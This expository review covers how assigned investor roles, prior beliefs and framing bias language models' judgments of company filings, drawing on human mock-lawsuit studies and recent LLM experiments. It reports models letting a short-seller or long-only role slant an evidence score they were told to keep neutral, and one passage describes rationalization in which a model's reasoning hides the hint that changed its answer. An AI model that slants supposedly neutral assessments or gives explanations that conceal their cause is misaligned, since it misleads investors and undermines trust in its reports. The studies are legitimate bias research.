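# Overconfidence and Confirmation Bias in Financial Analysis by Language Models: How Optimistic and Pessimistic Roles Shape the Conclusion

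## Financial judgments, assigned roles and the biases that can enter

A large language model is a computer program that generates text in reply to written instructions, called a prompt, using patterns learned from a very large body of writing. CFA Institute's *Managing LLM Bias in Investing* (2026) describes how such models are becoming part of investment research, portfolio analysis, risk management and client service. One common task is to read a company's documents and recommend buying, holding or selling its shares. The recommendation should depend on the company, but it can also depend on the wording of the request, what the user seems to believe, and the role the model is assigned in the prompt.

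Most of the material used in financial analysis is public. American listed companies file an annual report (Form 10-K) and quarterly reports (Form 10-Q) with the securities regulator, the SEC. These reports contain the financial statements, management's discussion of the results and a long list of risks. On earnings calls, executives present the latest figures and take questions from analysts. Analyst reports, written by banks or research firms, already contain a judgment, usually a rating and a target price, so a model given one receives an opinion as well as facts.

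Because full filings are long, many systems give the model only the parts that match a search query. Asaad, Mohamed and colleagues (2026), in *The Analyst in the Prompt*, used this approach on 3,575 filings with twelve models. They cut each filing into segments of roughly 400 tokens (a token is a word or part of one) and supplied eight segments at a time. Each model returned two scores between -1 and +1, with written rationales. The first, the evidence score, was meant to reflect the document alone, from -1 for bearish (bad for the shares) to +1 for bullish (good for them). The model could adapt the second score to a particular investor. Other systems have the model forecast revenue or earnings, or estimate the probability of some event.

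A role prompt, or persona, is an instruction that assigns the model an identity, such as "you are a short-seller" (an investor who profits when a share price falls). People have good reasons to use optimistic ("bull") and pessimistic ("bear") roles. A bear should find the lease obligation that a balanced summary would skip, and a bull should find the new product whose sales are still small. Some systems run both roles and have them debate. Users who want an answer suited to their own aims can instead provide a user profile, which describes the person the model serves and leaves the model's own role neutral.

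### Making a case and judging the evidence

A short-seller's memo is supposed to be one-sided. Its readers want the best case against the shares, know that is what they are getting, and can compare it with the case in favour. The same is true of a barrister's closing speech, or of a bull case that a model has been told to write.

Judging the evidence is a different task from arguing one side. Someone who asks how strong a company's finances look from its annual report wants the good and the bad weighed accurately. A one-sided answer fails at this, and the failure is hard to spot because the answer can cite the same pages as a fair one and sound equally reasonable. A prompt that assigns a bearish role and then requests an objective score combines the two tasks. Experiments can show whether the assigned role then biases the score.

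### Telling the errors apart

Suppose an invented company, Calder Pumps, increases its revenue by 12% in a year, from $500 million to $560 million, while its debt doubles from $200 million to $400 million. A model with no optimistic or pessimistic role reads the annual report and gives an evidence score of +0.1. This score is the neutral baseline, which is only a reference point because nobody has shown that +0.1 is the right score for Calder. Asaad and colleagues treat their own neutral condition the same way.

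Now the prompt makes the model a short-seller, the report stays the same, and the evidence score drops to -0.4. The role effect is the change that the role causes when the document does not change:

role effect = evidence score with the role − evidence score without it

For Calder that is -0.4 − 0.1, or -0.5.

Confirmation bias means giving evidence that fits an existing belief more weight than equally strong evidence against it. For example, a model whose training text was full of praise for Calder might treat the 12% growth as proof of demand and excuse the debt as investment. A role can trigger this bias, but either can occur without the other. A bearish role might simply lower every score by half a point, whether the news is good or bad, and a model with no role might still favour a famous company.

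A framing effect is a change in judgment caused by how equivalent information is worded or presented. For example, one prompt might introduce Calder's accounts with "the company has doubled its debt" and another with "the company has raised $200 million in new borrowing", with the same balance sheet following both. Any difference between the resulting scores would be due to the wording.

Sycophancy and herding both involve someone else's opinion. Sycophancy is moving an answer toward the user's stated or implied view further than that view warrants as evidence. For example, a user writes, "I'm convinced Calder is a buy," and the model raises its score to +0.5. Some movement might be fair if the user had given a reason or knew the pump business from the inside. Herding is copying an opinion found in the material instead of judging the facts. If the folder on Calder includes a bank's report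 with a "buy" rating, a model that herds returns "buy" without working out whether the company can service $400 million of debt. Since human analysts' ratings lean toward "buy", such a model will tend to lean that way too.

The remaining two errors can be detected only after the outcomes are known. Optimism bias means forecasts that are too high on average. If the model predicts 15% growth for Calder next year and the company grows 9%, that single miss proves little, but forecasts that were too high on average across several hundred companies would show a bias. Overconfidence is stated certainty that exceeds actual accuracy. Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, include in it both putting too high a probability on the events one expects and giving too narrow a range for an unknown number. A model that is "90% sure" Calder's next annual revenue will land between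 $610 million and $615 million has probably given too narrow a range. Pessimistic forecasts can also be overconfident, as in "Calder will certainly default." Overconfidence is a failure of calibration, the agreement between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a model is well calibrated, events it gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

A single "strong buy" on Calder could come from any of these errors or from none of them. Reading the rationale will rarely show which, but changing one thing at a time (the role, the opening sentence, the user's remark or the bank's report) can, at least for errors that can be identified without knowing how the forecasts turn out.

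### The mock lawsuit

Researchers made this kind of comparison with people long before language models existed. In the best-known study, *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995) gave pairs of people the same file from a real Texas lawsuit and assigned them to opposite sides. A motorcyclist was suing a car driver for $100,000 after a collision. The file was deliberately ambiguous. Stark and Milyavsky (2019), who reused it in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, note that no witness saw the impact, the driver admitted drinking earlier in the day, and the evidence conflicted on whether the drink had impaired him.

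Autor (2006) describes the procedure in the lecture notes *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*. Both people in a pair received the same 27 pages of testimony and knew that they had the same material. Before negotiating, each wrote down what a neutral third party would consider a fair settlement and guessed how much the judge had awarded. A guess within $5,000 of the actual award, $30,560, earned a $1 bonus, which gave participants a small incentive to be accurate. The pair then had 30 minutes to settle, with $1 of real money at stake for every $10,000 in the case and legal fees added every five minutes. If they failed to settle, the judge's award applied.

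The experimenters told some pairs their sides before they read the file, and told the others only after they had read it, guessed the award and named a fair settlement.

Pairs who knew their sides from the start reached agreement less often than pairs who learned them after reading the file. Everyone had the same 27 pages and, by the time the bargaining began, the same reasons to bargain hard. The pairs differed only in whether they knew their sides while reading. Autor adds that once the analysis accounted for how differently the two people saw the case, the timing of the role no longer seemed to matter. This is what one would expect if knowing their roles biased how people read the file.

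Stark and Milyavsky report that in a 1993 experiment using the same file, with 160 students, plaintiffs predicted an award $14,527 higher than defendants did, and their idea of a fair settlement was $17,709 higher. Both differences are large relative to an award of $30,560. Across the series of experiments, plaintiffs' predictions of the award were on average almost twice the defendants', according to Babcock and colleagues.

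The evidence that assigned roles reduce settlements, and by how much, is weaker than the evidence that they bias how people read a case file. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory and again found fewer settlements among people who knew their role before reading. But the effect was much smaller, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs the new data against rival hypotheses, gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success, partly because participants' tendency to weigh the legal arguments in their own favour fully accounted for the drop in settlements.

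Warning people about the bias did not help. Babcock and colleagues recall from their earlier work that people who heard about it expected it in their opponent and seemed to think themselves immune. Asking each side to list the weaknesses in its own case worked better. The average gap between the two sides' predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and the share of pairs failing to settle fell from 35% to 4%. There were only 49 pairs, but Stark and Milyavsky later tried a similar exercise on 468 law students and found that it reduced the bias in their predictions of the award, although their views of what would be fair stayed biased.

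The litigants in these experiments stood to gain from their side winning. A model in a bearish role has no short position, so people who argue on someone else's behalf are a closer comparison. *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention* (Spamann, 2020) assigned 391 law students to argue or judge a mock Supreme Court appeal about insider trading, then asked them in an anonymous survey who would win. Among students who had argued for the petitioner (the side bringing the appeal), 50% predicted that the petitioner would win, compared with 20% of those who had argued against and 40% of those who had acted as justices. Most had held their role for 40 minutes or less. Reminding some students that they were now giving their opinion as neutral observers made no detectable difference, although the sample was too small to rule out a moderate one.

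The nearest precedent in finance is *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010). Its 112 participants played the buyer of a company, the seller, or an agent advising one of the two, and all read the same packet about the firm. After advising their clients, the agents wrote a valuation that the clients would never see. They were told to be as impartial as possible and offered a bonus for coming close to an expert panel's figure. The panel, eight professors of accounting and finance, had valued the firm at $14 million. Sellers' agents valued it at $17.6 million on average and buyers' agents at $9.8 million.

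Buyers' agents recognized that their role had lowered their valuations, but they underestimated the effect. They put it at about $130,000, while their average valuation was $4.2 million below the panel's. In a follow-up experiment, 57% of agents bet that their valuation was within $1.5 million of the experts', but only 25% of all the agents' valuations were that close, so the agents were overconfident as well as influenced by their role. Professionals also showed a role effect. In a separate test on auditors from a large accounting firm, those who imagined that the company had hired them approved its accounting in 29% of cases, compared with 21% for those who imagined working for an outside investor.

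People have loyalties and like to stay consistent with what they have just argued. A language model may not work the same way, so none of this proves anything about models. Researchers can still apply the same method to a model by keeping the file fixed, changing the role and comparing the answers.

### What a judgment should respond to

That method is especially useful in finance, where the right answer may not be known for years, if ever. Spamann points out that a single prediction cannot reveal bias when the truth is unknown, but a systematic difference between randomly assigned roles can, because the two predictions cannot both be right. The difference does not show which side is wrong, since either the bull or the bear may be accurate, or both may be off by different amounts. If a bull scores Calder at +0.5 and a bear scores it at -0.4 from the same report, the assigned role influenced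 at least one of those scores.

A judgment of evidence should respond to the facts and not to the assigned role. If Calder's debt had tripled instead of doubling, the score should normally be lower, but it should stay the same if the only change is that the prompt now opens with "you are a short-seller". A model that gave every company a score of zero would be unaffected by its role, but its scores would be useless because they would also ignore the facts.

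The standard allows advice to suit the investor. A retired investor who cannot afford losses and a fund seeking growth may rightly get different recommendations on Calder from the same reading of its accounts. This is why Asaad and colleagues asked their models for two scores instead of one.

Two careful analysts can read Calder's report and disagree about the debt. One worries about having to refinance $400 million, possibly at higher rates, while the other expects the new factory to pay for itself in five years. The filing may not settle the question, so an honest model could reach either conclusion or report a wide range. But it would count against either analyst if they changed their assessment when they changed employers, with nothing new in the accounts.

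## How an assigned role changes the reading of the same filing

The early research on role prompts used exam questions, which have clear correct answers. In *Bias Runs Deep*, Gupta, Shrivastava and colleagues (2023) gave four models 19 identities, including a religious person, a physically disabled person and a supporter of Barack Obama, and tested them on 24 collections of questions in mathematics, law, medicine and other subjects. Although the identities had no bearing on the correct answers, ChatGPT-3.5 scored about a third lower on average as a physically disabled person than as an able-bodied one. It often refused to answer, citing the disability, but for some identities its accuracy also fell on the questions it did attempt. An instruction not to make stereotypical assumptions made little or no difference.

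Those models are long out of date, and later results are more mixed. In *Principled Personas*, Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) found that casting a model as an expert in the subject usually helps or makes no significant difference, while irrelevant details in the role can lower performance by almost 30 percentage points. According to *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy* (2026), expert roles improve writing and information extraction but lower accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. The effect also depends heavily on the model. In *SLMJury* (2026), models marked answers as right or wrong, and some prompts cast them as "lenient" markers. That role lowered Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy from 86.8% to 76.6% but changed Qwen3-14B's by about a tenth of a percentage point.

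A company filing has no answer key, so Asaad and colleagues measured role effects instead of errors.

### One outlook, given in three ways

The 3,575 filings date from 2013 to 2024 and come from large American companies in the S&P 500, with at most six from any one company. All twelve models are open-weight, so anyone can download and run them. The researchers used the setting that minimizes random variation, to avoid mistaking chance differences between answers for effects of the assigned role.

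The prompts assigned nine investor roles and a neutral baseline. The short-seller prompt described an activist "skeptical of management narratives" and added, "Probe for accounting concerns, hidden liabilities, and downside risk." The long-only investor, who buys shares and never bets against them, was told to "lean toward identifying upside drivers and durable strengths in the filing". The other seven roles were a risk manager, a credit analyst, a value investor, a momentum trader, an investor with an environmental, social and governance (ESG) mandate, a sell-side analyst who writes for a broker's clients, and an ordinary retail investor. The baseline prompt described a careful financial analyst and included the instruction "Reason only from the evidence shown to you."

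Whatever the role, every request opened with the same instruction to give two scores. The first was an evidence-only assessment "independent of any persona, role or user profile", reflecting what a neutral analyst would conclude from the passages alone. This score "must not depend on the user". The second was a personalized recommendation, in which the models could express the role.

Each outlook reached the model in up to three ways. In the first, called here the own-passages condition, the role shaped both the search query and the prompt, so a short-seller and a long-only investor could receive different parts of the same filing. In the same-passages condition, a neutral query picked eight passages once per filing, and every role received those eight. The profile condition used the same eight passages, but the model kept its neutral role and an extra line described the user. For example,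 the profile used in place of the short-seller role described someone "tail-risk-focused" who gives heavy weight to debt and bad news.

If a role effect remains when every role gets the same passages, the role has changed how the model interprets them; otherwise, the search caused the effect. The roles did change the search. With its own query, the short-seller drew 20.9% of its passages from the risk factors, compared with 13.9% for the neutral analyst.

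### Bias, retention, shrinkage and leakage

Asaad and colleagues estimated each role effect with a regression that compares scores only within the same filing. Since every filing received every role, this gives the average role effect across all filings. Below, *own*, *same* and *profile* stand for this average effect on the evidence score in each condition, and *personal* stands for the profile's effect on the personalized score. The vertical bars show absolute values, since a bull and a bear move scores in opposite directions.

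bias = |own|

retention = |same| ÷ |own|

shrinkage = 1 − |profile| ÷ |same|

leakage = |profile| ÷ (|profile| + |personal|)

In the short-seller role, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored filings 0.23 below the neutral baseline when it chose its own passages. When it read the same passages as the baseline, the gap was 0.195, about 85% of the original. When the user held the pessimistic outlook instead of the model, the gap fell to 0.045, which is 77% smaller than 0.195. Roughly 0.035 of the original gap therefore came from the choice of passages and 0.15 from making the outlook the model's own role, while neither change removed the remaining 0.045.

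Leakage is the evidence score's share of the total movement in the two scores. If a profile moves the evidence score by 0.05 and the personalized score by 0.45, leakage is 0.05 ÷ 0.50, or 0.10. A value of zero means the evidence score did not move, and 0.5 means both scores moved equally. Because leakage is a ratio, a large change in the personalized score can make it low even when the evidence score also moves.

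The headline averages cover only four of the nine roles: short-seller, risk manager, long-only and ESG. These had matching user profiles and the strongest effects. The momentum trader also had a matching profile, but Asaad and colleagues left it out because its effect was close to zero. The averages therefore describe roles chosen for their strong effects, not investor roles in general.

### What remains when every role reads the same passages

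Across those four roles and twelve models, an average of 69% of the role effect remained when the passages were identical, with individual models ranging from 44% to 89%. Before the passages were made identical, the average bias was 0.20 on a scale from -1 to +1.

The table gives the short-seller and long-only effects for each model, with leakage averaged over the four headline profiles.

| Model | Short-seller, own passages | Short-seller, same passages | Long-only, own passages | Long-only, same passages | Leakage |
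|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | -0.23 | -0.20 | +0.20 | +0.14 | 0.11 |
| gpt-oss-120b | -0.36 | -0.33 | +0.14 | +0.07 | 0.34 |
| gpt-oss-20b | -0.16 | -0.10 | +0.08 | +0.02 | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | -0.47 | -0.43 | +0.09 | +0.06 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | -0.74 | -0.72 | +0.22 | +0.17 | 0.29 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | -0.42 | -0.38 | +0.13 | +0.08 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | -0.37 | -0.34 | +0.06 | +0.01 | 0.19 |
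| Qwen3.5-9B | -0.28 | -0.25 | +0.09 | +0.02 | 0.12 |
| gemma-4-31B | 0.00 | +0.01 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 0.15 |
| gemma-4-26B | -0.16 | -0.14 | +0.15 | +0.09 | 0.17 |
| gemma-4-E4B | -0.24 | -0.18 | +0.02 | -0.03 | 0.18 |
| gemma-4-E2B | -0.13 | -0.10 | +0.05 | +0.01 | 0.19 |

The 69% figure combines very different results for the short-seller and long-only roles. Averaged over the twelve models, the short-seller effect barely weakens when the passages are fixed, from -0.30 to -0.26. The long-only effect halves, from +0.11 to +0.05. The pessimistic role therefore works almost entirely by changing how the models interpret the text, while much of the optimistic role's smaller effect comes from retrieving more favourable passages. Because the two effects are unequal, averaging a short-seller's score with a long-only investor's would not recover the neutral baseline.

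Larger models are not consistently less affected by the assigned role. The larger gpt-oss model is more affected than the smaller one, but among the Llama models the smaller is more affected. Llama-3.1-8B, which marked too leniently in *SLMJury*, is the most affected model. When it takes the role of a short-seller, its scores on the same eight passages fall by 0.72, more than a third of the scale.

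gemma-4-31B is at the other end, with short-seller and long-only effects of +0.01 each on identical passages. A model can therefore take on a short-seller's role and still return nearly the same evidence score. But as a credit analyst, gemma-4-31B scored filings 0.30 higher than the neutral baseline with its own passages and 0.17 higher with the shared ones, the largest credit effects among the twelve models. The headline average, in which gemma-4-31B has a bias of only 0.02, excludes the credit role because it had no matching user profile.

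In the coefficients Asaad and colleagues report, the two smallest Gemma models gave filings higher scores as risk managers, by 0.18 and 0.11 with their own passages, although most of the other models gave much lower ones. These results do not quite support the paper's statement that all twelve models agree on the direction of the short-seller, risk-manager and long-only effects.

Further checks covered only two of the models. Hiding the companies' names left at least 97% of the role effect in place, so the effect does not depend on what a model remembers about a famous firm. With 16 or 32 passages instead of eight, between 87% and 98% of the effect remained when every role received the same passages.

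### Coca-Cola, October 2023

To show what the averages mean for one company, Asaad and colleagues chose the filing with the widest gap between the long-only and short-seller scores, the quarterly report that Coca-Cola filed on 24 October 2023. A reasonable analyst could read this filing optimistically or pessimistically. The company had $15.4 billion in cash and short-term investments, but it was also fighting the American tax authority in a case with an estimated cost of $5.6 billion, and it faced a new global minimum tax.

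When each role used its own search results, the two evidence scores were 1.20 apart. The passage about the $15.4 billion ranked second in the long-only investor's results but ninth in the short-seller's. The model received only the top eight passages, so it did not receive this one in the short-seller role.

When both roles received identical passages, which included both the cash and the tax case, the gap between them fell to 0.50, but their recommendations were still opposed. The long-only role returned +0.20 and recommended buying, while the short-seller returned -0.30 and recommended selling.

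The choice of passages explains 58% of the disagreement on this filing, since fixing the passages reduces the gap from 1.20 to 0.50. Asaad and colleagues conclude instead that interpretation accounts for the larger part. Coca-Cola is unusual in this respect. Averaged over the twelve models, the gap between the long-only and short-seller roles falls only from 0.40 to 0.32 when the passages are fixed. Choosing the filing with the widest gap probably favoured one where the two searches had found very different material. The example is good evidence that a role can reverse a recommendation on identical text, but it doesn't reliably indicate how much of the effect usually comes from the search.

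The written explanations for both roles use the same facts and invent none. For the short-seller, the tax dispute and the coming tax rules were "major red flags", and management's confidence might be "overoptimistic". For the long-only investor, the dispute was "a known risk but manageable", given the company's finances. However, these explanations may not show how the model arrived at the evidence score. The long-only explanation mentions "your focus on durable strengths", which suggests that it accompanied the personalized score, where the model was allowed to adapt to the role.

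The researchers also compared the evidence explanations alone, for DeepSeek-V3.1 over the whole sample. They converted each explanation into a list of numbers representing its meaning and measured how similar it was to the neutral analyst's explanation of the same filing, with 1 as the closest possible match. The median similarity was 0.72 when each role had its own passages, 0.81 with shared passages and 0.85 with user profiles. Sharing the passages brought the explanations closer together than switching to a profile did, but switching to a profile had the larger effect on the scores. The role therefore influenced the model's verdict more than the passages did, while the passages mainly determined what it wrote about.

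### Describing the user instead of the model

The evidence score moved much less when the pessimistic outlook belonged to the user rather than the model. For the short-seller, the shift shrank by 51% to 87% depending on the model, with a median of 73%. Among the 37 combinations of model and role in which the role had shifted the score by at least 0.05 on shared passages, the median reduction was 61%, though the shift grew in five of them. On the Coca-Cola filing, the evidence scores all lay between +0.10 and +0.20, whether the profile was optimistic, pessimistic or absent.

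That is a large improvement for a small change in the prompt, but the experiment changed several things at once. The user profiles are milder than the roles. The short-seller's prompt instructs the model to look for hidden liabilities, while the corresponding profile only describes what the user cares about. The profile condition also keeps the neutral analyst's line, "Reason only from the evidence shown to you", which none of the nine roles contains. Some of the improvement may come from that line. A fair comparison would add it to the short-seller's prompt or remove it from the profile condition.

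Some independent evidence suggests that it matters in itself whether a model adopts an outlook or serves someone who holds it. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026), models judged whether arguments would change a person's mind, either while playing that person or as outside observers. As observers, they weighted most features of an argument closer to the way human judgments implied, with less interference from the role. The study covered online persuasion, not finance, but the contrast is similar to that between being a short-seller and working for one.

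Asking for two separate scores helps less than one might hope. Every effect in the table appeared even though the model could express its role's opinions in a personalized score. The separation worked better when the outlook came as a user profile, with leakage below 0.5 in all twelve models. Leakage averaged 0.19, but it was 0.05 for Llama-3.3-70B and 0.37 for Qwen3.6-35B. Labelling a score "neutral" therefore does not guarantee that the model has kept the user's preferences out of it.

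Combining profiles with separate outputs worked least well for smaller companies. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the only model Asaad and colleagues checked for this, the remaining effect was two to four times as large for companies worth less than $10 billion as for those worth more than $50 billion. The absolute amounts were small, since the remaining effect over the whole sample was below 0.06 for every profile. The researchers suggest that the model has less information about smaller companies or that their filings follow standard patterns less closely. All the companies were in the S&P 500, and either explanation would imply worse results for the thousands of listed firms outside the index, which the researchers did not test.

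Rewriting the roles as user profiles reduced the role effect much less on medical research reviews than on company filings. The researchers gave DeepSeek-V3.1 the roles of clinician, insurer and patient advocate and found a median role effect of 0.114, which the user profiles lowered only to 0.101. The large reductions on company filings may therefore depend on the particular roles and profiles used there.

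### Shifted scores can still rank companies

A biased score can still help predict returns. For each role, Asaad and colleagues sorted about 3,400 filings by evidence score and followed the shares for a year. Averaged over the twelve models and adjusted for the market, the top fifth beat the bottom fifth by 2.7 percentage points when the model played a short-seller and by 3.8 when it played a long-only investor. The value investor's ranking did best, at 5.6 points. Only the risk manager's ranking was of no use, with a difference of 0.08 points.

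A role can lower every score without changing the companies' ranking. Suppose the neutral baseline is +0.1 for Calder Pumps, the invented company from the previous section, and +0.3 for a competitor. A bearish role that subtracts 0.5 from both gives -0.4 and -0.2. The competitor still ranks higher, but an investor who sells anything below zero would now sell both.

Scoring every company with the same role and using only the ranking is therefore safer than acting on the scores themselves. The worst approach would be to compare one company's score from a bullish assistant with another's from a bearish one. Even with a single role, the ranking is not entirely reliable, because a role shifts some companies' scores more than others, and rankings from different roles can disagree even when each contains some useful information.

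The results on returns warrant caution because the filings are up to 13 years old, and models trained on later text may have learned what happened to the companies. Hiding the companies' names showed that the role effect does not depend on such knowledge, but the ability to predict returns might depend on it. Asaad and colleagues do not present the scores as a trading strategy.

### Were the models only doing as they were told?

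One could argue that a model told to look for hidden liabilities is following its instructions when it returns a low score. On this view, the role effect is obedience rather than bias, just as a barrister who argues a client's case is doing what the role requires.

But the same request also required the evidence score to stay independent of any role. A model that fully obeyed the request as a short-seller would have searched hard for liabilities, put its suspicions into the personalized score and left the evidence score unchanged. gemma-4-31B came very close to this in the short-seller role. Most of the other models did not, and the changes in their evidence scores were errors by the prompt's standard.

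This settles whether the models failed, but not why. The request gave them two conflicting instructions, and the role came later and was more vivid. When the models gave way to the role, they may still have been obeying an instruction, but the wrong one.

The results for the nine roles partly support this explanation. The retail investor's prompt calls only for a careful reading by a non-expert, and its effect on shared passages never exceeds 0.09 in either direction. Most of the largest effects come from the short-seller and the risk manager, whose prompts instruct the model to look for trouble. The credit analyst is an exception. Its prompt focuses on debt and the chance of deterioration, yet with its own passages it raised the score in eleven of the twelve models. The role may have changed the question the model was answering. A lender mainly wants to know whether a company will repay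 its debts, and a typical S&P 500 company will, so the filing can look better to a lender than to someone wondering whether the shares will rise.

With DeepSeek-V3.1, the median role effect was 0.14 on company filings, but only 0.024 on government reports and 0.012 on court opinions. These differences should be smaller if a model carried the slant of its role equally into every score. Asaad and colleagues argue that a role has more influence where the document leaves more room for interpretation. An annual report can support several views of a share, whereas for court opinions the model had to say whether the reasoning supported the court's own decision, which it nearly always does.

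This comparison is only suggestive. The roles outside finance were milder, since a judicial clerk and a legal scholar have different priorities but are not on opposite sides, as a short-seller and a long-only investor are. The medical reviews also had a built-in right answer, and the effect there was almost as large as in finance.

*Same Claim, Different Judgment* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) provides a different kind of evidence against simple obedience. The researchers asked 22 models whether financial claims were true, after describing an investor with a weakness such as following the crowd. Some descriptions named the weakness openly, and others only implied it through a story. A model that was simply following instructions should respond more to the open version. For true claims, the models' performance changed less with the open version than with the implied one, though this result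 rests on only 23 of the 144 claims. For false claims there was little difference. The changes were also smaller in larger models, whereas size made no consistent difference to the role effects on filings.

The two studies that tested financial roles on commercial models do not resolve the dispute, but they show that role effects also occur in those models. Liu and colleagues' panel included GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *THEATRON* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini-2.5-Flash and two Qwen models traded Apple and Tesla shares over 102 days, using the same prices, news and filings in every role. In all 24 comparisons, a trader with a role acted differently from one without. As an "overconfident" trader, Gemini bought Tesla every day in each of five runs when its prompt contained only the role description. This was a crude version of overconfidence, but following the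 role was not a failure, because nobody had asked these traders to be neutral.

### Is it motivated reasoning?

Psychologists call it "motivated reasoning" when people reason toward the conclusion they want rather than an accurate one. In the mock lawsuit described earlier, participants with money at stake came to favour their own side, although nobody had told them to look for weaknesses in the other side's case.

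*Modeling Motivated Reasoning in Law* (Cho, Hoyle and Hermstrüwer, 2025) applies the term to language models. The researchers had two models summarize 200 Swiss court rulings as a judge, a prosecutor, a lawyer for one side, or with no role. Summaries written as a lawyer left out more of the facts. But in the lawyer's prompt, the researchers asked for arguments supporting the client and rebuttals of likely counterarguments, so they had effectively requested a selective summary. The instructions to be balanced went to the judge and the prosecutor, whose summaries were less one-sided, although the researchers stress that selection occurred even with such instructions.

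The study's measure of favouritism also provides only weak evidence that an assigned role slants a summary. The measure is the share of facts helpful to the defence that a summary includes, minus the share of unhelpful ones. Summaries written in the role of defence lawyer scored 0.01 or 0.04, depending on which model did the checking, while those written with no role scored about 0.05. However, readers with Swiss legal training saw a clear slant toward the assigned side in summaries of ten cases. The slant may lie more in emphasis and argument than in which facts appear.

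Pate, He and colleagues (2026), in *Replicating Human Motivated Reasoning Studies with LLMs*, reran four political experiments on ten models without roles to test whether the models showed the same motivated reasoning as people. In one of the original studies, people who expected to have to justify their party affiliation moved toward their party's position on an energy law. No model's answers strongly tracked the human results across the conditions of any experiment. A smaller test with demographic roles did not produce a match either. Many models declined to answer so often that the researchers excluded them from some comparisons.

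These replications count against the idea that models reason like motivated people whenever a prompt contains the right cues. They are less informative about investor roles, because a model without an assigned role has no political party to be reminded of. They also dealt with politics, and the researchers compared patterns of opinion rather than testing whether a score changed after an instruction to keep it the same.

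Wang and colleagues provide a closer test, because their traders had both a financial role and results to react to. Loss-averse people tend to hold on to losing investments. If the role had reproduced this tendency, the "loss-averse" traders should have been more inclined than traders without a role to hold after a loss rather than after a gain. The researchers found no significant difference, so the models seem to have picked up the reputation of a loss-averse investor without the behaviour that defines one.

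*Catching rationalization in the act* (Mirtaheri and Belkin, 2026) defines motivated reasoning more narrowly, as cases where a hint in the prompt changes a model's answer and the model's written reasoning justifies that answer without mentioning the hint. Mirtaheri and Belkin could often detect this from the model's internal activity before it wrote any reasoning. The Coca-Cola explanations do not hide their source in this way. In the short-seller role, the model begins its explanation by identifying itself as an activist short-seller. But the answer format for these explanations puts the evidence score first, so unless a model reasons before it answers, its explanation cannot have led to the score.

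"Motivated reasoning" therefore fairly describes how the answers look from outside, since the same facts are used to support opposite conclusions, but the evidence doesn't establish that it happens inside the model. Conflicting instructions could explain much of the short-seller's effect, and a changed question could explain the credit analyst's. "Role effect" is the safer name because it doesn't imply a cause. To separate the causes, researchers would need a role that has a stake in the conclusion but no instructions on how to read the filing, such as "your fund has bet against this company", with no mention of probing or scepticism. The students in the mock lawsuit were in much the same position, but none of the nine investor roles was.

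## Confirmation bias: prior beliefs about companies and resistance to counter-evidence

A model with no assigned role can still favour one side. Its training text includes a lot about well-known companies, and what the model learns from it works like a prior belief, an opinion held before seeing the evidence in the prompt. CFA Institute calls this implicit bias and distinguishes it from bias in visible choices, such as which sources to use.

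A prior belief can determine a model's answer when the evidence is evenly balanced. It can also make the model discount evidence against that belief, and only this second effect is confirmation bias. The two are hard to tell apart from the model's output, because either can lead it to keep recommending a share as bad news accumulates.

### Balanced arguments about 427 companies

In *Your AI, Not Your View*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested six models on 427 companies that had been in the S&P 500 continuously for five years. They chose prominent firms so that the models would probably know them from training. A seventh model, Gemini-2.5-Pro, wrote eight arguments about each company, four for buying and four for selling. Each argument described a fictional event or figure and gave its effect on the share price as a 5% rise or a 5% fall.

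The six models then received equal numbers of buy and sell arguments in random order and had to answer "buy" or "sell". For Diamondback Energy, the buy arguments were a cost-saving water venture and a low valuation, and the sell arguments were disappointing wells and little protection against falling oil prices. One model chose "buy", explaining that two gains of 5% "outweigh" two losses of 5%. Because the stated effects cancel out, Lee and colleagues infer that such a choice reveals the model's prior view of the company.

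They repeated the question ten times per company and calculated a score:

preference score = |buys − sells| ÷ (buys + sells)

A score of 1 means all ten answers were the same, and 0 means they were split five to five. The table gives average scores for three of the eleven sectors, and for the largest and smallest 25% of companies by market value.

| Model | Technology | Energy | Basic materials | Largest companies | Smallest companies |
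|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama4-Scout | 0.90 | 0.96 | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.83 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.86 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.46 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.43 | 0.40 |
| Mistral-24B | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.38 |

The choice of model matters much more than the sector. Llama4-Scout gave nearly the same answer every time for most companies, while GPT-4.1 and Mistral-24B gave less consistent answers and showed no significant difference between their highest and lowest sectors. The scores of these two models overstate their leanings, because ten random answers rarely split evenly, and a model that answered at random would still average about 0.25.

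The vertical bars also remove the direction of the preference. A score of 0.96 for energy could come from a model that always buys energy shares, always sells them, or always buys some companies and always sells others. One of the study's main conclusions is that most models prefer large companies, but the scores show only that most models answer more consistently about large companies, not that they favour them. This consistency is what one would expect if training left models with firmer opinions about firms that receive more coverage.

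### Adding evidence against the model's choice

Next, Lee and colleagues took the highest-scoring groups of companies for each model and supplied more arguments against the model's usual answer than for it, such as three against and two for. They measured the flip rate, the share of trials in which the model changed from its usual answer.

When the models received only opposing arguments, they flipped their answers almost every time. When the prompt also included some support for the usual answer, flip rates dropped sharply, even though the opposing arguments still outnumbered the supporting ones. Llama4-Scout and DeepSeek-V3, which had the highest preference scores, were especially unlikely to flip, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini-2.5-flash flipped more often.

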